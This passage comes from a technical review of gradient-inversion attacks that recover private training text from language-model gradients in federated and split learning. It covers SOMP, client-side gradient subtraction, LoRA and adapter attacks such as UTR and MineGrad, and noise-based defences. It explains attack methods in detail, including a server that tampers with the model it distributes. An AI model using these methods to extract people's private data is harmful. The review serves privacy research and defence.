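Many people train language models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. Rounding to BF16, a common 16-bit format, can change a number by up to about 0.4 per cent, which is enough to push a true token past DAGER's thresholds. With BF16 gradients and no added noise, DAGER scored zero, while TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on the decoder and from 72.2 to 65.5 on the encoder.

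DAGER doesn't always score zero with 16-bit gradients. In its original experiments, it scored above 99 on two LLaMA models at 16-bit precision. The difference could come from a more precise 16-bit format or different thresholds. A client therefore shouldn't rely on rounding for protection.

Rounding and noise also gave little protection in split learning. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, attacked GPT-2 at a cut after its sixth block. Their attack recovered 94.2 per cent of tokens from the activations alone and 97.4 per cent when it also used the gradients. The attack kept most of that improvement when the gradients were rounded or had noise added. An attacker in split learning sees a separate gradient row for each token, so it doesn't have to estimate a shared space first.

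### Results on an encoder

EmbeddingGemma-300M applies positional information inside its attention layers, which makes DAGER's search for the right word order infeasible. Kalikman and colleagues therefore compared TIGER with LAMP, using 16-token texts and a classification loss with random labels. The table gives ROUGE-1:

| Texts | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, noise 0.00001 | LAMP, no noise | LAMP, noise 0.00001 |
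|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 48.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 87.8 | 27.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 71.0 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| 16 | 60.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 22.9 |

Without noise, TIGER recovered most of the tokens even from batches of 16 texts. The weakest noise tested removed nearly all of TIGER's lead over LAMP for batches of four or more. *TIGER* attributes this sensitivity to searching for all the tokens at once. The classification loss may also have produced smaller gradients than next-token training, so the same noise would have had more effect.

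LAMP was a weak opponent here. It scored 9.8 on single texts, compared with 89.6 on BERT in its original tests.

Recovery of word order declined most as texts got longer. For a single text without noise, ROUGE-1 fell from 90.8 at 16 tokens to 82.1 at 128, while ROUGE-L fell from 86.7 to 43.8. At 256 tokens, the scores were 64.5 and 26.5. The rank limit doesn't explain this decline, because 256 tokens fill only a third of EmbeddingGemma's 768 dimensions.

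### The claim about differential privacy

*TIGER* presents these results as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. But its tests add Gaussian noise to each gradient entry without first limiting the size of each text's gradient, and the paper reports no privacy budget. DP-SGD, the standard method, needs the size limit for its privacy guarantee, because otherwise one unusual text could change the gradient by any amount. Balunović and colleagues made the same distinction between adding noise and guaranteeing privacy when they tested LAMP in 2022, and Li and Li make it for SOMP.

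The noise was also weak by the standards of DP-SGD. A fairly typical client might limit each text's gradient to length 1 and add noise with a standard deviation equal to that limit. Each entry would then get noise of about 1 for a single text, or 0.125 for an average over eight. The strongest noise in the TIGER tests was 0.001. The comparison is rough because the tests didn't limit the gradients' length. Doing so only rescales each text's contribution, so it wouldn't remove the subspace, but it could make that contribution much smaller relative to the noise.

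SPEAR++, a successor to *SPEAR*, comes closer to testing DP-SGD because it includes both gradient clipping and added noise. It reports 75 per cent accuracy on batches of 20 inputs with a clipping limit of 2 and noise of 0.0001. That noise is still tiny compared with the limit, and the data weren't text.

The claim to be first is also doubtful if additive noise alone counts as the defence. LAMP scored 69.6 on single sentences with BERT at a noise level of 0.01, ten times the highest level in the TIGER tests. However, that noise lowered the model's task score from 0.557 to 0.364, where 1 is perfect.

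Gemma-3-4B tolerated noise better. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented facts and tested it with four-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, and it fell close to chance when the noise reached 1. A client could therefore add ten times as much noise as TIGER was tested against, with little loss of accuracy on this measure.

Testing TIGER at a noise level of 0.01 would show whether the extra noise is a usable defence. If TIGER still recovered most of a single text, no level of additive noise would both hide the text and preserve this model's accuracy. If its score fell to the level of chance overlap, the noise would hinder this attack while preserving accuracy, though a better attack might still succeed. A fall to chance seems likely for batches of eight, where recovery was already close to that level at 0.001. For single texts, TIGER scored 71.1,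 so the outcome is unclear.

The result may not apply to other models. In DAGER's tests on GPT-2, noise of 0.001 or more lowered accuracy on film reviews from over 87 per cent to below 80, so a client training that model could tolerate much less noise.

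## SOMP and gradient subtraction: separating many texts in one aggregate

DAGER and TIGER test individual tokens against the space that a gradient spans. This test stops working once a batch has about as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. Two attacks from 2026 work on larger batches by testing whole sentences. SOMP (Subspace-Guided Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which Li and Li introduced in March, looks for the few sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. In November, Shrikanth and colleagues described an attack that subtracts the gradient of each sentence it recovers, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. In this second attack, the attacker is an ordinary client that sees only the average gradient of everyone else's texts.

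Sentences are easier to tell apart than tokens because their gradients are much longer vectors. A token vector in GPT-2 base has 768 numbers, so at most 768 of them can be linearly independent. A sentence's gradient has one number for every weight in the model, well over 100 million, so the gradients of a few hundred different sentences are almost certain to be linearly independent. If an attacker had a list that included all the true sentences, it could in principle work out which ones were in the batch. Producing that list is hard because ten-token sentences drawn from a pool of 1,000 tokens allow 10³⁰ possibilities.

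### How SOMP narrows the search

SOMP first reduces the vocabulary to a pool of plausible tokens. An attention layer divides its query matrix into blocks of columns, called heads, which compute attention separately. GPT-2 base has 12 heads with 64 columns each. SOMP cuts the first layer's query gradient into the same blocks and ranks every token by a weighted sum of these measures:

- the distance between the token's query vector and the space that a head's block of the gradient spans, averaged over the most informative heads
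- how much that distance varies between heads, since a token that fits one head by chance should fit others badly
- how many near-zero values the token's embedding produces when multiplied by parts of the feed-forward gradient, where more zeros count in its favour

The pool holds 960 tokens for a single text and 3,200 for a batch of 16 or more.

The distance measure should stop being useful on long texts. A block with 64 columns can distinguish at most 64 dimensions of query vectors, and a few hundred tokens would normally fill them all, which would put every candidate at distance zero. Li and Li don't explain how SOMP avoids this, and the measure seems to be a weak guide in their tests. On batches of eight long film reviews, raising its weight from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the recovery score from 74.7 to 53.4.

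The second stage builds candidate sentences from the pool by beam search. It scores each extension by how well the resulting hidden state fits the second layer's query gradient, again head by head, and adds a bonus for fluency. Penalties for repeated tokens and phrases keep the search from producing the same sentence many times. Unlike DAGER, SOMP doesn't reject tokens that miss a fixed threshold in the second layer, so a slightly poor fit at one position doesn't rule out the whole sentence.

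### Choosing the sentences that add up

The last stage computes the gradient gᵢ of every candidate sentence and looks for a small set that explains the observed gradient g. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for finding a few components of a mixed signal. Let r be the part of g that the chosen sentences don't yet explain, which at the start is all of it. At each step, SOMP selects the candidate

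i = arg maxᵢ |⟨gᵢ, r⟩| / ‖gᵢ‖,

where ⟨gᵢ, r⟩ is a dot product. This is the sentence whose gradient points most nearly along r, in either direction. SOMP then recalculates the weights αⱼ of all the chosen sentences by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights, and updates

r = g − Σ αⱼgⱼ.

It stops when r is close to zero or when it has chosen as many sentences as the batch contains, a number the attacker must know.

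Suppose a model has three weights and the batch holds two texts. The observed gradient, (1.5, 1, 1), is the average of the first two gradients below.

| Candidate | Gradient | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First true text | (3, 0, 1) | 1.74 | Already chosen |
| Second true text | (0, 2, 1) | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| False candidate | (1, −1, 2) | 1.02 | 0.10 |

SOMP chooses the first text and gives it a weight of 0.55, which leaves r = (−0.15, 1, 0.45). The second text now fits r far better than the false candidate does, so SOMP chooses it next. Recalculating both weights gives 0.5 each and reduces r to zero.

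SOMP can also choose wrongly at the first step, because a false sentence that mixes words from both texts might have a gradient closer to the average than either true sentence's. SOMP could later shrink the false sentence's weight but would never remove it from the results, so the quality of the candidate list is important.

For a classifier, a candidate's gradient also depends on its label, which the attacker doesn't know, so SOMP gives every candidate the same label. With two classes this is harmless, because the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, the selection formula ignores the sign, and the weights can be negative. With more classes, the gradients for different labels no longer lie along one line, and Li and Li offer only an informal argument that the ranking changes little.

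### What SOMP recovered

The largest gains came on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. These are ROUGE-2 scores, with DAGER as Li and Li re-implemented it:

| Attack and model | 1 review | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER on GPT-J-6B | 94.3 | 72.0 | 58.4 | 39.2 |
| SOMP on GPT-J-6B | 96.5 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| DAGER on GPT-2 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 42.5 |
| SOMP on GPT-2 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 86.3 | 68.5 |

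The two attacks perform about equally on a single review, so the improvement comes from separating texts rather than from handling length. On eight reviews with GPT-J-6B, the gradient-matching attacks GRAB and LAMP scored 2.0 and 0.3.

On 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but their ROUGE-L scores for smaller batches are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix, so these are probably ROUGE-2 as well. Oddly, SOMP did better on 16 reviews than on eight. One likely reason is that it uses a wider beam for larger batches. In a separate test on eight reviews, widening the beam from 2 to 12 raised the score from 37.1 to 79.3, which suggests that the candidate search limited recovery more than any lack of information in the gradient did. Li and Li also report that SOMP recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, and that its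 lead over DAGER held on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B.

The evidence that SOMP outperforms DAGER on short sentences is weaker. On 16 CoLA sentences with GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 89.7 and the re-implemented DAGER scored 84.8. But *DAGER* reports perfect scores for batches of 16 and 32 CoLA sentences on LLaMA-2 7B, which has the same hidden dimension. SOMP's lead may therefore be due to a poor re-implementation of DAGER.

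SOMP also did no better than DAGER when clients took several training steps before sending an update. On GPT-2 and film-review sentences, with ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SOMP's ROUGE-1 was 95.3, compared with 95.4 for DAGER in the DAGER paper. Li and Li left out the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, at which DAGER had done worst.

In tests on Qwen3 in five languages, the scores for 16 reviews were 84.4 for Chinese, 83.5 for English, 82.3 for German, 78.1 for Italian and 72.8 for French. Li and Li suggest that the model's tokeniser splits Italian and French words into more pieces, which makes the texts longer, but they give no token counts.

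Even weak noise sharply reduces SOMP's recovery. Li and Li identify the token pool as a weak spot, because later stages can't restore a true token that the first stage drops. They didn't test noise on batches of several texts, the setting they designed the attack for.

### An attack from another client

SOMP's attacker is the server, but a client can also learn about the others' data from two successive global models, as *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) pointed out. In *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, Wilson used consecutive updates to reconstruct other clients' images, then improved the reconstructions with an image-generating model. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) considers a client that also manipulates the updates it sends.

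The client in the work of Shrikanth and colleagues follows the protocol. After subtracting its own share from the average update, it repeats these steps on the gradient that remains:

1. List the tokens the other clients used, from the nonzero rows of the embedding gradient.
2. Build candidate sentences from those tokens by beam search.
3. Check which candidates really contributed to the gradient.
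4. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences and start again, until a pass finds nothing new.

The search in step 2 uses the gradient of the output layer, which has one row per token. When "warfarin" is the true next word after "the patient takes", training moves the layer's weight row for "warfarin" towards the model's hidden state at that point. The negative of a token's gradient row is the sum of the hidden states at the points where that token came next, minus a background term that is similar in every row. The attack runs each partial sentence through the model and favours next tokens whose negative gradient rows point in the same direction as the resulting hidden state. Because the model is a decoder, a correct partial sentence gives the same hidden state as in the client's model.

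The attack also adds a small bonus for fluency. It recovered 100 of 128 sentences in the main experiment, but only 48 without the bonus and none without the comparison with the gradient rows. Increasing the bonus to a weight of 0.1 reduced the number to 32.

Before comparing directions, the attack rescales the rows and removes what they have in common, a step called whitening. With 128 texts, whitening raised the number recovered from 52 to 123 for company emails and from 29 to 117 for medical text, but lowered it from 111 to 100 for film reviews. Shrikanth and colleagues connect the drop to the many repeated phrases in the film review dataset, but leave the cause open.

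### Checking a sentence before subtracting it

If the attacker subtracts a false sentence, the mistake adds error to the remaining gradient and corrupts everything recovered afterwards. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* describes this problem in a different kind of attack that also uses subtraction. Many earlier attacks had no way to confirm their results, and *No More Guessing* tries to provide one with a separate test for numerical records.

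The check that Shrikanth and colleagues use relies on scale. If a sentence was in the training data, its whole gradient must be present in the average, multiplied by one number β. With four clients that each average over 32 texts, for example, β would be 1/128 for every sentence. For each distinct token in the candidate except the last, the attack calculates the embedding gradient g that the candidate would produce, and compares it with the observed row r for that token:

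β = ⟨g, r⟩ / ‖g‖².

It then tests whether the same β fits a second quantity, the gradient at the output of the first transformer block, summed over every position where that token occurred. The attack accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens pass, their values of β nearly agree, and one of those tokens is near the end of the sentence. The last condition rules out incomplete sentences.

A token that occurs in several texts usually fails to match, because its observed row mixes contributions from all of them. Subtracting the gradient of an accepted text removes that text's contributions. Suppose the texts are "the patient takes warfarin every morning" and "the patient slept badly". "Takes", "warfarin" and "every" occur only in the first text, which gives that text the three matches it needs. The second text has only "slept", since "badly" is last and never serves as an input. The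 attack accepts the first text and subtracts its gradient. The rows for "the" and "patient" then contain only the second text's contributions, so both tokens match and, with "slept", are enough to confirm the second text.

The main experiment used Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and film-review sentences from SST-2. Four other clients each trained on 32 texts of at most 16 tokens, for a total of up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49, for a total of 100 (78.1 per cent). Every sentence the attack accepted was correct. From a similar mixture of 128 texts from company emails, the attack recovered names, a street address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's visit.

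### Why the design of the first block matters

The second quantity in the check is available only for some models. In most transformers, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, a block applies attention and then passes the result to a feed-forward network, so the network's input at "warfarin" already depends on "the patient takes". Pythia and GPT-J instead use parallel-residual blocks, in which attention and the feed-forward network both take the block's input and the block adds their outputs.

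In the first block of a parallel model, the feed-forward network sees only the token's own embedding. The attacker can calculate the network's internal activation a for every token in the vocabulary, whatever the context. The gradient of the network's output matrix is then

G = Σ D_tok · a_tokᵀ,

where the sum runs over the distinct tokens and D_tok is the total gradient at the block's output for all occurrences of that token. G and the activations are known, so the attacker can solve for every D_tok by least squares.

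This equation also shows how the attack avoids DAGER's limit. The solution is unique if the activations of the distinct tokens are independent. Each activation has one number per hidden unit of the feed-forward network, which is 3,072 numbers in Pythia-160M, four times the hidden dimension. The limit is therefore 3,072 distinct tokens, however often each one is repeated. The main experiment had 921 distinct tokens, more than the hidden dimension of 768 but far fewer than 3,072. Solving the equation doesn't reveal the sentences, because D_tok still merges all the contexts in which a token appeared.

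For models with sequential blocks, Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version of the attack without this quantity, and it worked much less well. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences across three datasets and four batch settings, but only 38 were correct. It accepted none from mixtures of 512 texts. GPT-2's tied embeddings also make it harder to identify tokens, so its block design may not be the only cause. On Mistral-7B, a sequential model with untied embeddings, the attack recovered seven of 32 short sentences. Most of the evidence for this kind of leak therefore comes from Pythia and GPT-J, and someone fine-tuning a LLaMA-type model can't assume the same recovery rates.

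### More clients, more texts and longer texts

Shrikanth and colleagues report a highest recovery of 80.2 per cent for mixtures whose token count is four times the hidden dimension. The only setting they list that fits this figure is GPT-J-6B with 16 clients, 64 texts per client and 16 tokens per text. In that setting, the attack would have recovered 821 of 1,024 texts.

Beyond that, recovery falls towards zero as the mixture grows. On Pythia-160M, with 512 texts of up to 16 tokens each, a total of about 11 times the hidden dimension, the attack recovered 42 film-review sentences, 48 email texts and 76 medical texts. More texts mean more shared tokens, so fewer sentences have three tokens that appear in no other sentence. If the attack can't confirm any sentence in the first pass, it has nothing to subtract and stops.

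The number of clients seems to matter only because it affects the total number of texts. With texts of up to eight tokens, the attack recovered 43.2 per cent of 512 sentences when 64 clients had eight sentences each, and 40.8 per cent when four clients had 128 each. This is expected, since a plain average doesn't show who contributed what. Joining a large group protects a client about as much as larger batches from the existing members would. Secure aggregation wouldn't stop this attack because the attacker uses only the combined result.

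Longer texts are much harder to recover. With the same model, dataset and number of texts, raising the length limit from 8 to 16 tokens cut recovery from over 40 per cent to 8 per cent. In a smaller mixture of 32 email texts, recovery was perfect up to 48 tokens per text and dropped sharply at 96.

Longer texts also make the attack less reliable. The paper's abstract describes exact recovery "with 100% precision", but precision on the emails was 80 per cent at 64 tokens and 66.7 per cent at 96, meaning a third of the sentences accepted at 96 tokens were wrong. The check requires only three matching tokens however long the text is, and one wrong word in a long text may barely change the gradients at distant positions. The 96-token test had up to 3,072 tokens, the same four-to-one ratio to the hidden dimension as the 80.2 per cent result. The ratio alone is therefore a poor predictor of how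 much an attacker will recover.

The attack is fast on small mixtures. With 32 texts of up to eight tokens, it recovered at least 90.6 per cent on the two Pythia models in 34 to 69 seconds. With 64 texts of up to 16 tokens, it took between 11 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why the rival attacks scored zero

In the same experiments, DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, including those well below the rank limit. DAGER's result is mainly due to how Shrikanth and colleagues counted recovered sentences. Their clients trained on next-token prediction, in which DAGER always misses a text's last token. An attack that recovered the first seven tokens of every eight-token text would score zero on exact recovery but 92 on ROUGE-2. DAGER's near-perfect ROUGE scores in its own next-token tests are therefore consistent with zero exact recovery here.

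Other choices also put DAGER at a disadvantage in the larger settings. Shrikanth and colleagues stopped each search after ten million extensions and counted runs that reached this limit as complete failures. They also left out DAGER's method of dropping the weakest directions when the space is full, although they report that this method produced no candidates in a separate test.

FILM works best on models that have memorised some of the private data, but here it attacked models that had not yet trained on that data. The reasons for SOMP's zeros are less clear, and the appendix that discusses the other two attacks doesn't cover SOMP. Shrikanth and colleagues wrote their own version of SOMP because Li and Li had published no code they could use. In the original tests, SOMP had perfect ROUGE scores for one or two CoLA sentences on GPT-J-6B, so it does recover some texts exactly. Those experiments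 appear to have used classification, in which the last token contributes to the gradient. SOMP finds tokens in the attention gradients, as DAGER does, so it probably also misses the last token in next-token training.

The new attack also had higher BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 scores than its rivals in almost all settings. This is better evidence of an advantage because these scores count partial recovery, but the size of the advantage depends on how well the re-implementations work.

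### Noise, clipping and the server's optimiser

Adding noise to the shared gradients reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tested. The check accepts only very small mismatches, so, as with DAGER, recovery may have failed more because the check is strict than because the gradient lacks information. They didn't try looser tolerances.

Clipping, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set length, had no effect on the attack because it multiplies every entry by the same factor, which becomes part of β. Weighting clients by the amount of data they hold changes β in the same way, and with this weighting the attack recovered 101 sentences instead of 100.

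Letting clients take several local steps also made no difference across 20 combinations of step count and learning rate. This is surprising because every tested amount of noise defeated the attack, and later steps use slightly different weights, so their gradients don't exactly match the ones the attacker calculates. The weights may have changed too little in these tests to matter.

The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which divides each entry of the average gradient by a running measure of that entry's size. In the first round, this turns almost every entry into plus or minus the same number, so the update is no longer a sum of the individual gradients and the client can't subtract its own share or anyone else's. Shrikanth and colleagues tested only the first round and caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

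## Attacks on LoRA adapter gradients

The attacks on federated learning described so far use gradients of full weight matrices. If a client trains only small adapters, how well this protects its text depends mainly on how the number of tokens in a batch compares with the adapter's rank, r. At commonly used ranks, a server that follows the protocol recovers much less text than it would from full gradients, but a server that tampers with the model can get around this limit.

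### What the two adapter gradients contain

With LoRA's correction AB added to the frozen weights W, a layer computes Y = XW + XAB, where X has one row per token. Papers that write each token as a column put the update as W + BA, but A still acts on the input first. Writing G for ∂L/∂Y, the gradients are

∂L/∂A = XᵀG · Bᵀ

∂L/∂B = Aᵀ · XᵀG.

XᵀG is the gradient that full fine-tuning would produce for W, so the client sends two compressed versions of it. A's gradient has r columns, each a weighted sum of complete token vectors. B's gradient contains the input only after A has reduced each token vector from d numbers to r. An attacker who wants to test candidate embeddings would therefore start with A's gradient.

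In the earlier three-dimensional example, the tokens (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) produced a gradient with columns (0.5, 1, 2) and (−1, 1, −1). Suppose the layer has a rank-1 adapter with B = (1, 1). A's gradient is then the sum of those columns, (−0.5, 2, 1). Neither token is a multiple of this vector, so the span check rejects both. If the batch held only the first token, A's gradient would be −0.5 times that token's vector, and the check would find it.

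A's gradient can generally span the space of all b token vectors only if b is at most r. When b is larger, the true tokens usually fail the span check along with the false ones. With a full gradient, by contrast, every candidate passes when there are too many tokens.

Training typically starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter has no effect at first. The formula shows that in the first step, A's gradient is then zero but B's is not. Because the server knows A, it could in principle multiply every vocabulary embedding by A and run the span check on the shortened vectors, as long as the batch has fewer than r tokens. Starting B at zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the first step is safe.

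The rank limit also applies only to a single adapter's gradient in a single training step. The query and value adapters in the same layer receive the same X, so an attacker could put their gradients side by side and get up to 2r directions. If the client trains on the same texts again, B will have changed, so the first layer's gradient will reveal new mixtures of the same embeddings. In split learning, adapters don't shrink the messages, which is why BiSR worked on a client that trained with LoRA.

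### DAGER at high and ordinary ranks

Petrov and colleagues tested their attack on LoRA by running the span check on A's gradient. They first fine-tuned the model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, for three epochs so that B had moved away from zero. With r = 256 and batches of four film-review sentences, the attack scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2. Four such sentences have roughly 100 tokens, well below the rank. *DAGER* calls this rank standard for LLaMA-2, but the test did not use that model.

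That rank is higher than usual. *MineGrad* gives the typical range as 1 to 64, citing the paper that introduced LoRA. At about 25 tokens per sentence, a rank-64 adapter has room for two film-review sentences, while a rank-16 adapter doesn't have room for one. DAGER's result therefore shows that LoRA itself doesn't block the attack, but it is weak evidence about clients who use ordinary ranks.

Meerza and colleagues tested a more typical size, with batches of four CoLA sentences. One method was SLoRA, a federated version of LoRA, at rank 32. The other was FedAdapter, which inserts small extra networks into the model, here with a width of 32. They compared DAGER with their own attack, FedSpy-LLM, a form of gradient matching that also penalises guesses outside the space the observed gradient spans. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

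| Model and attack | Full gradients | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, DAGER | 90.3 | 61.2 | 39.1 |
| BERT base, FedSpy-LLM | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2, DAGER | 100 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, DAGER | 100 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, FedSpy-LLM | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Word order suffered more. With SLoRA, ROUGE-2 was between 24 and 42 for both attacks on all three models.

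For adapters, FedSpy-LLM adds a second penalty on the part of each guess that lies in directions the gradient doesn't cover. As the paper describes it, this penalty measures almost the same thing as the first. When a batch has more tokens than the rank, the true embeddings also lie partly outside the space the gradient covers, so both penalties can push the search away from the right answer.

Four CoLA sentences contain about 30 words in total, so some batches would fit within a rank of 32 and others wouldn't, which makes DAGER's partial recovery plausible. Its results on longer texts are harder to explain. With GPT-2 and SLoRA, DAGER still scored 58.3 on four film reviews, which should far exceed the rank. This may be because SLoRA includes a phase of ordinary training to find good starting values for the adapters. Meerza and colleagues attacked at randomly chosen points in training, so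 some of their attacks may have used more than adapter gradients. A client that lowers its rank should still make both attacks less effective, but these figures don't show by how much.

Another attack, ReCIT, targets personal details instead of whole texts. It combines tokens extracted from the gradients with details the model has memorised. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested it on company emails, personal conversations and question-answering text. The clients used full fine-tuning, LoRA, FedAdapter or Offsite-Tuning, another method that trains only part of a model. With every method, ReCIT extracted fewer personal details as the batch grew from 2 to 16 to 128 texts, so a client that trains LoRA adapters on very small batches is still more exposed than one that uses larger batches.

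### UTR: a bag of words, then sentences

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, introduced UTR (Unordered-word-bag-based Text Reconstruction), which attacks bottleneck adapters rather than LoRA. A bottleneck adapter reduces each token's vector from d numbers to m, sets negative values to zero (ReLU), and expands the result back to d numbers. They say the attack wouldn't apply directly to other methods that train a small part of a model.

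The adapter's first layer has m units, each with a weight vector and a bias. If only one token activates a unit, the weight gradient is that token's vector multiplied by some number, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the vector exactly. For example, a weight gradient of (0.5, 0, 1) and a bias gradient of 0.5 give (1, 0, 2). If several tokens activate the unit, the division gives a weighted mixture of their vectors. LoRA adapters have no bias or activation function, so this division isn't possible for them.

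UTR collects these ratios from all m units and uses the space they span. Dividing a vector by a number doesn't change its direction, so this is essentially DAGER's span check with m in place of d. The attack continues as follows:

1. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the frozen embedding layer and keeps those whose vectors lie in the space revealed by an adapter placed directly after that layer. This gives an unordered bag of tokens.
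2. It builds partial sentences by adding tokens from the bag one at a time.
3. It drops sentences that repeat a word immediately, break a grammar rule or combine words with unrelated meanings.
4. It runs the rest through a frozen transformer layer and checks whether the result lies in the space revealed by the next adapter.
5. It keeps the best matches and extends them until none can grow further.

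In one test on two CoLA sentences, the bag contained "Jason", "persuaded", "desert" and "deceived", among other tokens. UTR assembled them into "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family" and "the child was never deceived".

The main tests used BERT base, GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5-7B, with m set to half the hidden dimension (384 for BERT and 640 for GPT-2 large), far wider than the adapters Meerza and colleagues tested. On CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, UTR scored at least 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of one to eight texts. On Qwen, it scored 100 on all three datasets with 128 texts. On GPT-2 large, it also scored 100 for 128 CoLA sentences, but on the two film-review datasets its score dropped from 100 or nearly 100 at 32 texts to zero at 64.

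The adapter's width is a more likely cause of this drop than GPT-2's one-directional attention, which Chen, Luo and colleagues suggest, because Qwen2.5 also has one-directional attention. Their analysis shows that the attack can identify at most as many independent token vectors as the adapter has units. In 1,280 trials on CoLA, the number of tokens it recovered levelled off just below that limit. Sixty-four film reviews of about 20 words each contain about 1,300 words, twice the number of units in GPT-2 large's adapter.

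The results on CoLA are harder to reconcile with that limit, because the 128 sentences contain nearly 1,000 words. Repeated words take up little extra room in the first stage, but repetition helps much less in the second, where a token's vector also depends on the words around it. The tolerance of the span check may partly explain the results, since a loose tolerance kept recovery high on large batches while a strict one made it collapse. CoLA also includes deliberately ungrammatical sentences, some of which a grammar filter should reject.

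The experiments used only the first two transformer layers of each model, because the full models wouldn't fit on the available graphics card. The comparison with earlier attacks is also unreliable. The LAMP scores are identical to those *DAGER* reports for LAMP on full gradients, so they don't show how well LAMP works on adapters.

A client could weaken UTR by using a narrower adapter. Recovery fell steadily as the adapter width m shrank from the full hidden dimension to an eighth of it. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, lowered recovery by about 15 per cent. Deeper adapters lowered it by about 10 per cent for batches below 64 and 80 per cent for larger ones. Leaving out the adapter after the embedding layer should help more, because the attack's first stage uses that adapter to identify single tokens.

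### MineGrad: a server that changes the mixture

DAGER and UTR take the mixture of tokens in the client's gradient as given, whereas in *MineGrad* a malicious server controls it. The server sends the client a tampered pre-trained model in which the token vectors pass through the layers almost unchanged. It also sets the adapters so that a single token, at a position the server has chosen, dominates each column of A's gradient. (The paper swaps the names of A and B.) The server can then read one token from each column and order the tokens by the positions the columns target.

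One adapter still reveals at most r tokens, but the server can target different positions in different layers. With r = 4, four layers are enough for a 16-token text, and the attack needs only one round. Using several layers at rank 2 gave the same scores as one layer at rank 16. Zero initialization doesn't protect the client either, because the server picks the initial values and can keep A's gradient from vanishing.

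Most of the experiments used text, and a separate test used small images. The text models were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, trained to classify news, reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions. For single texts of 16 tokens at LoRA rank 4, ROUGE-L was 100 on BERT base and both sizes of RoBERTa, and between 91 and 94 on BERT large. On GPT-2, the attack recovered more than 99 per cent of the tokens. With 32-token texts on RoBERTa base, it recovered about 79 per cent of the tokens it targeted.

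| Texts in batch | Tokens recovered, lowest and highest of five datasets |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

These percentages overstate how much readable text the server gets. For a batch, the attack finds a set of tokens for each position but not which text each token came from, so the server would still have to assemble the sentences.

The attack also works after a single step of Adam, which would generally make DAGER's span check fail. The first Adam step keeps the sign of every entry in the gradient, and the signs are enough to find the most similar embedding in the vocabulary. Dropout in the attention layers had more effect, lowering recovery to between 92 and 95 per cent at a rate of 0.1 and to about 60 per cent at 0.4.

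A client that checked the model could probably detect the tampering. The altered model assigns nearly all its probability to one class whatever the text, so testing it on a few labelled examples would expose the problem. If the server claims to be using a public model, the client can compare the weights with the published ones. The gradients also seem unusually large, since noise with a standard deviation of 1 barely affected recovery.

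*MineGrad* argues that clients usually don't check the model's performance. Federated training often runs in the background, for example on a phone charging overnight, and the server may have the text before anyone notices that the model performs badly. The attack doesn't try to preserve accuracy, but the paper points out that an earlier attack on full fine-tuning did. Testing accuracy alone might therefore miss a more careful attacker.

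Lowering the rank gives little protection against this attack, because the server can compensate by using more layers. Training adapters in only one or two layers would limit the number of tokens the server could read in a round. MineGrad reads tokens from the adapters on the value and output matrices, so leaving those out would block the attack as designed, though a server might adapt it to other matrices. But the client may not have these choices, since Meerza and colleagues note that in many federated systems the server defines the adapters and distributes them to the clients.

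## Defences for federated fine-tuning

A client can protect its text by leaving out part of the gradient, training on altered text, combining its gradient with other clients' so that the server sees only the total, or limiting each text's influence and adding noise. Only the last approach, differentially private training, limits what future attacks could learn about a text. It also takes more computation and usually makes the model less accurate, so researchers keep proposing less demanding defences. The evidence for those defences depends on which attacks the researchers tested.

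### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many tests of a defence run existing attacks on the defended gradient. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, argued that this can make a defence look stronger than it is. Their own attack trains a small neural network to turn gradients into text:

1. The server computes the gradients of texts in its auxiliary data.
2. It applies the client's defence to those gradients.
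3. It trains the network to predict each text from its defended gradient.
4. It feeds the client's real message to the network.

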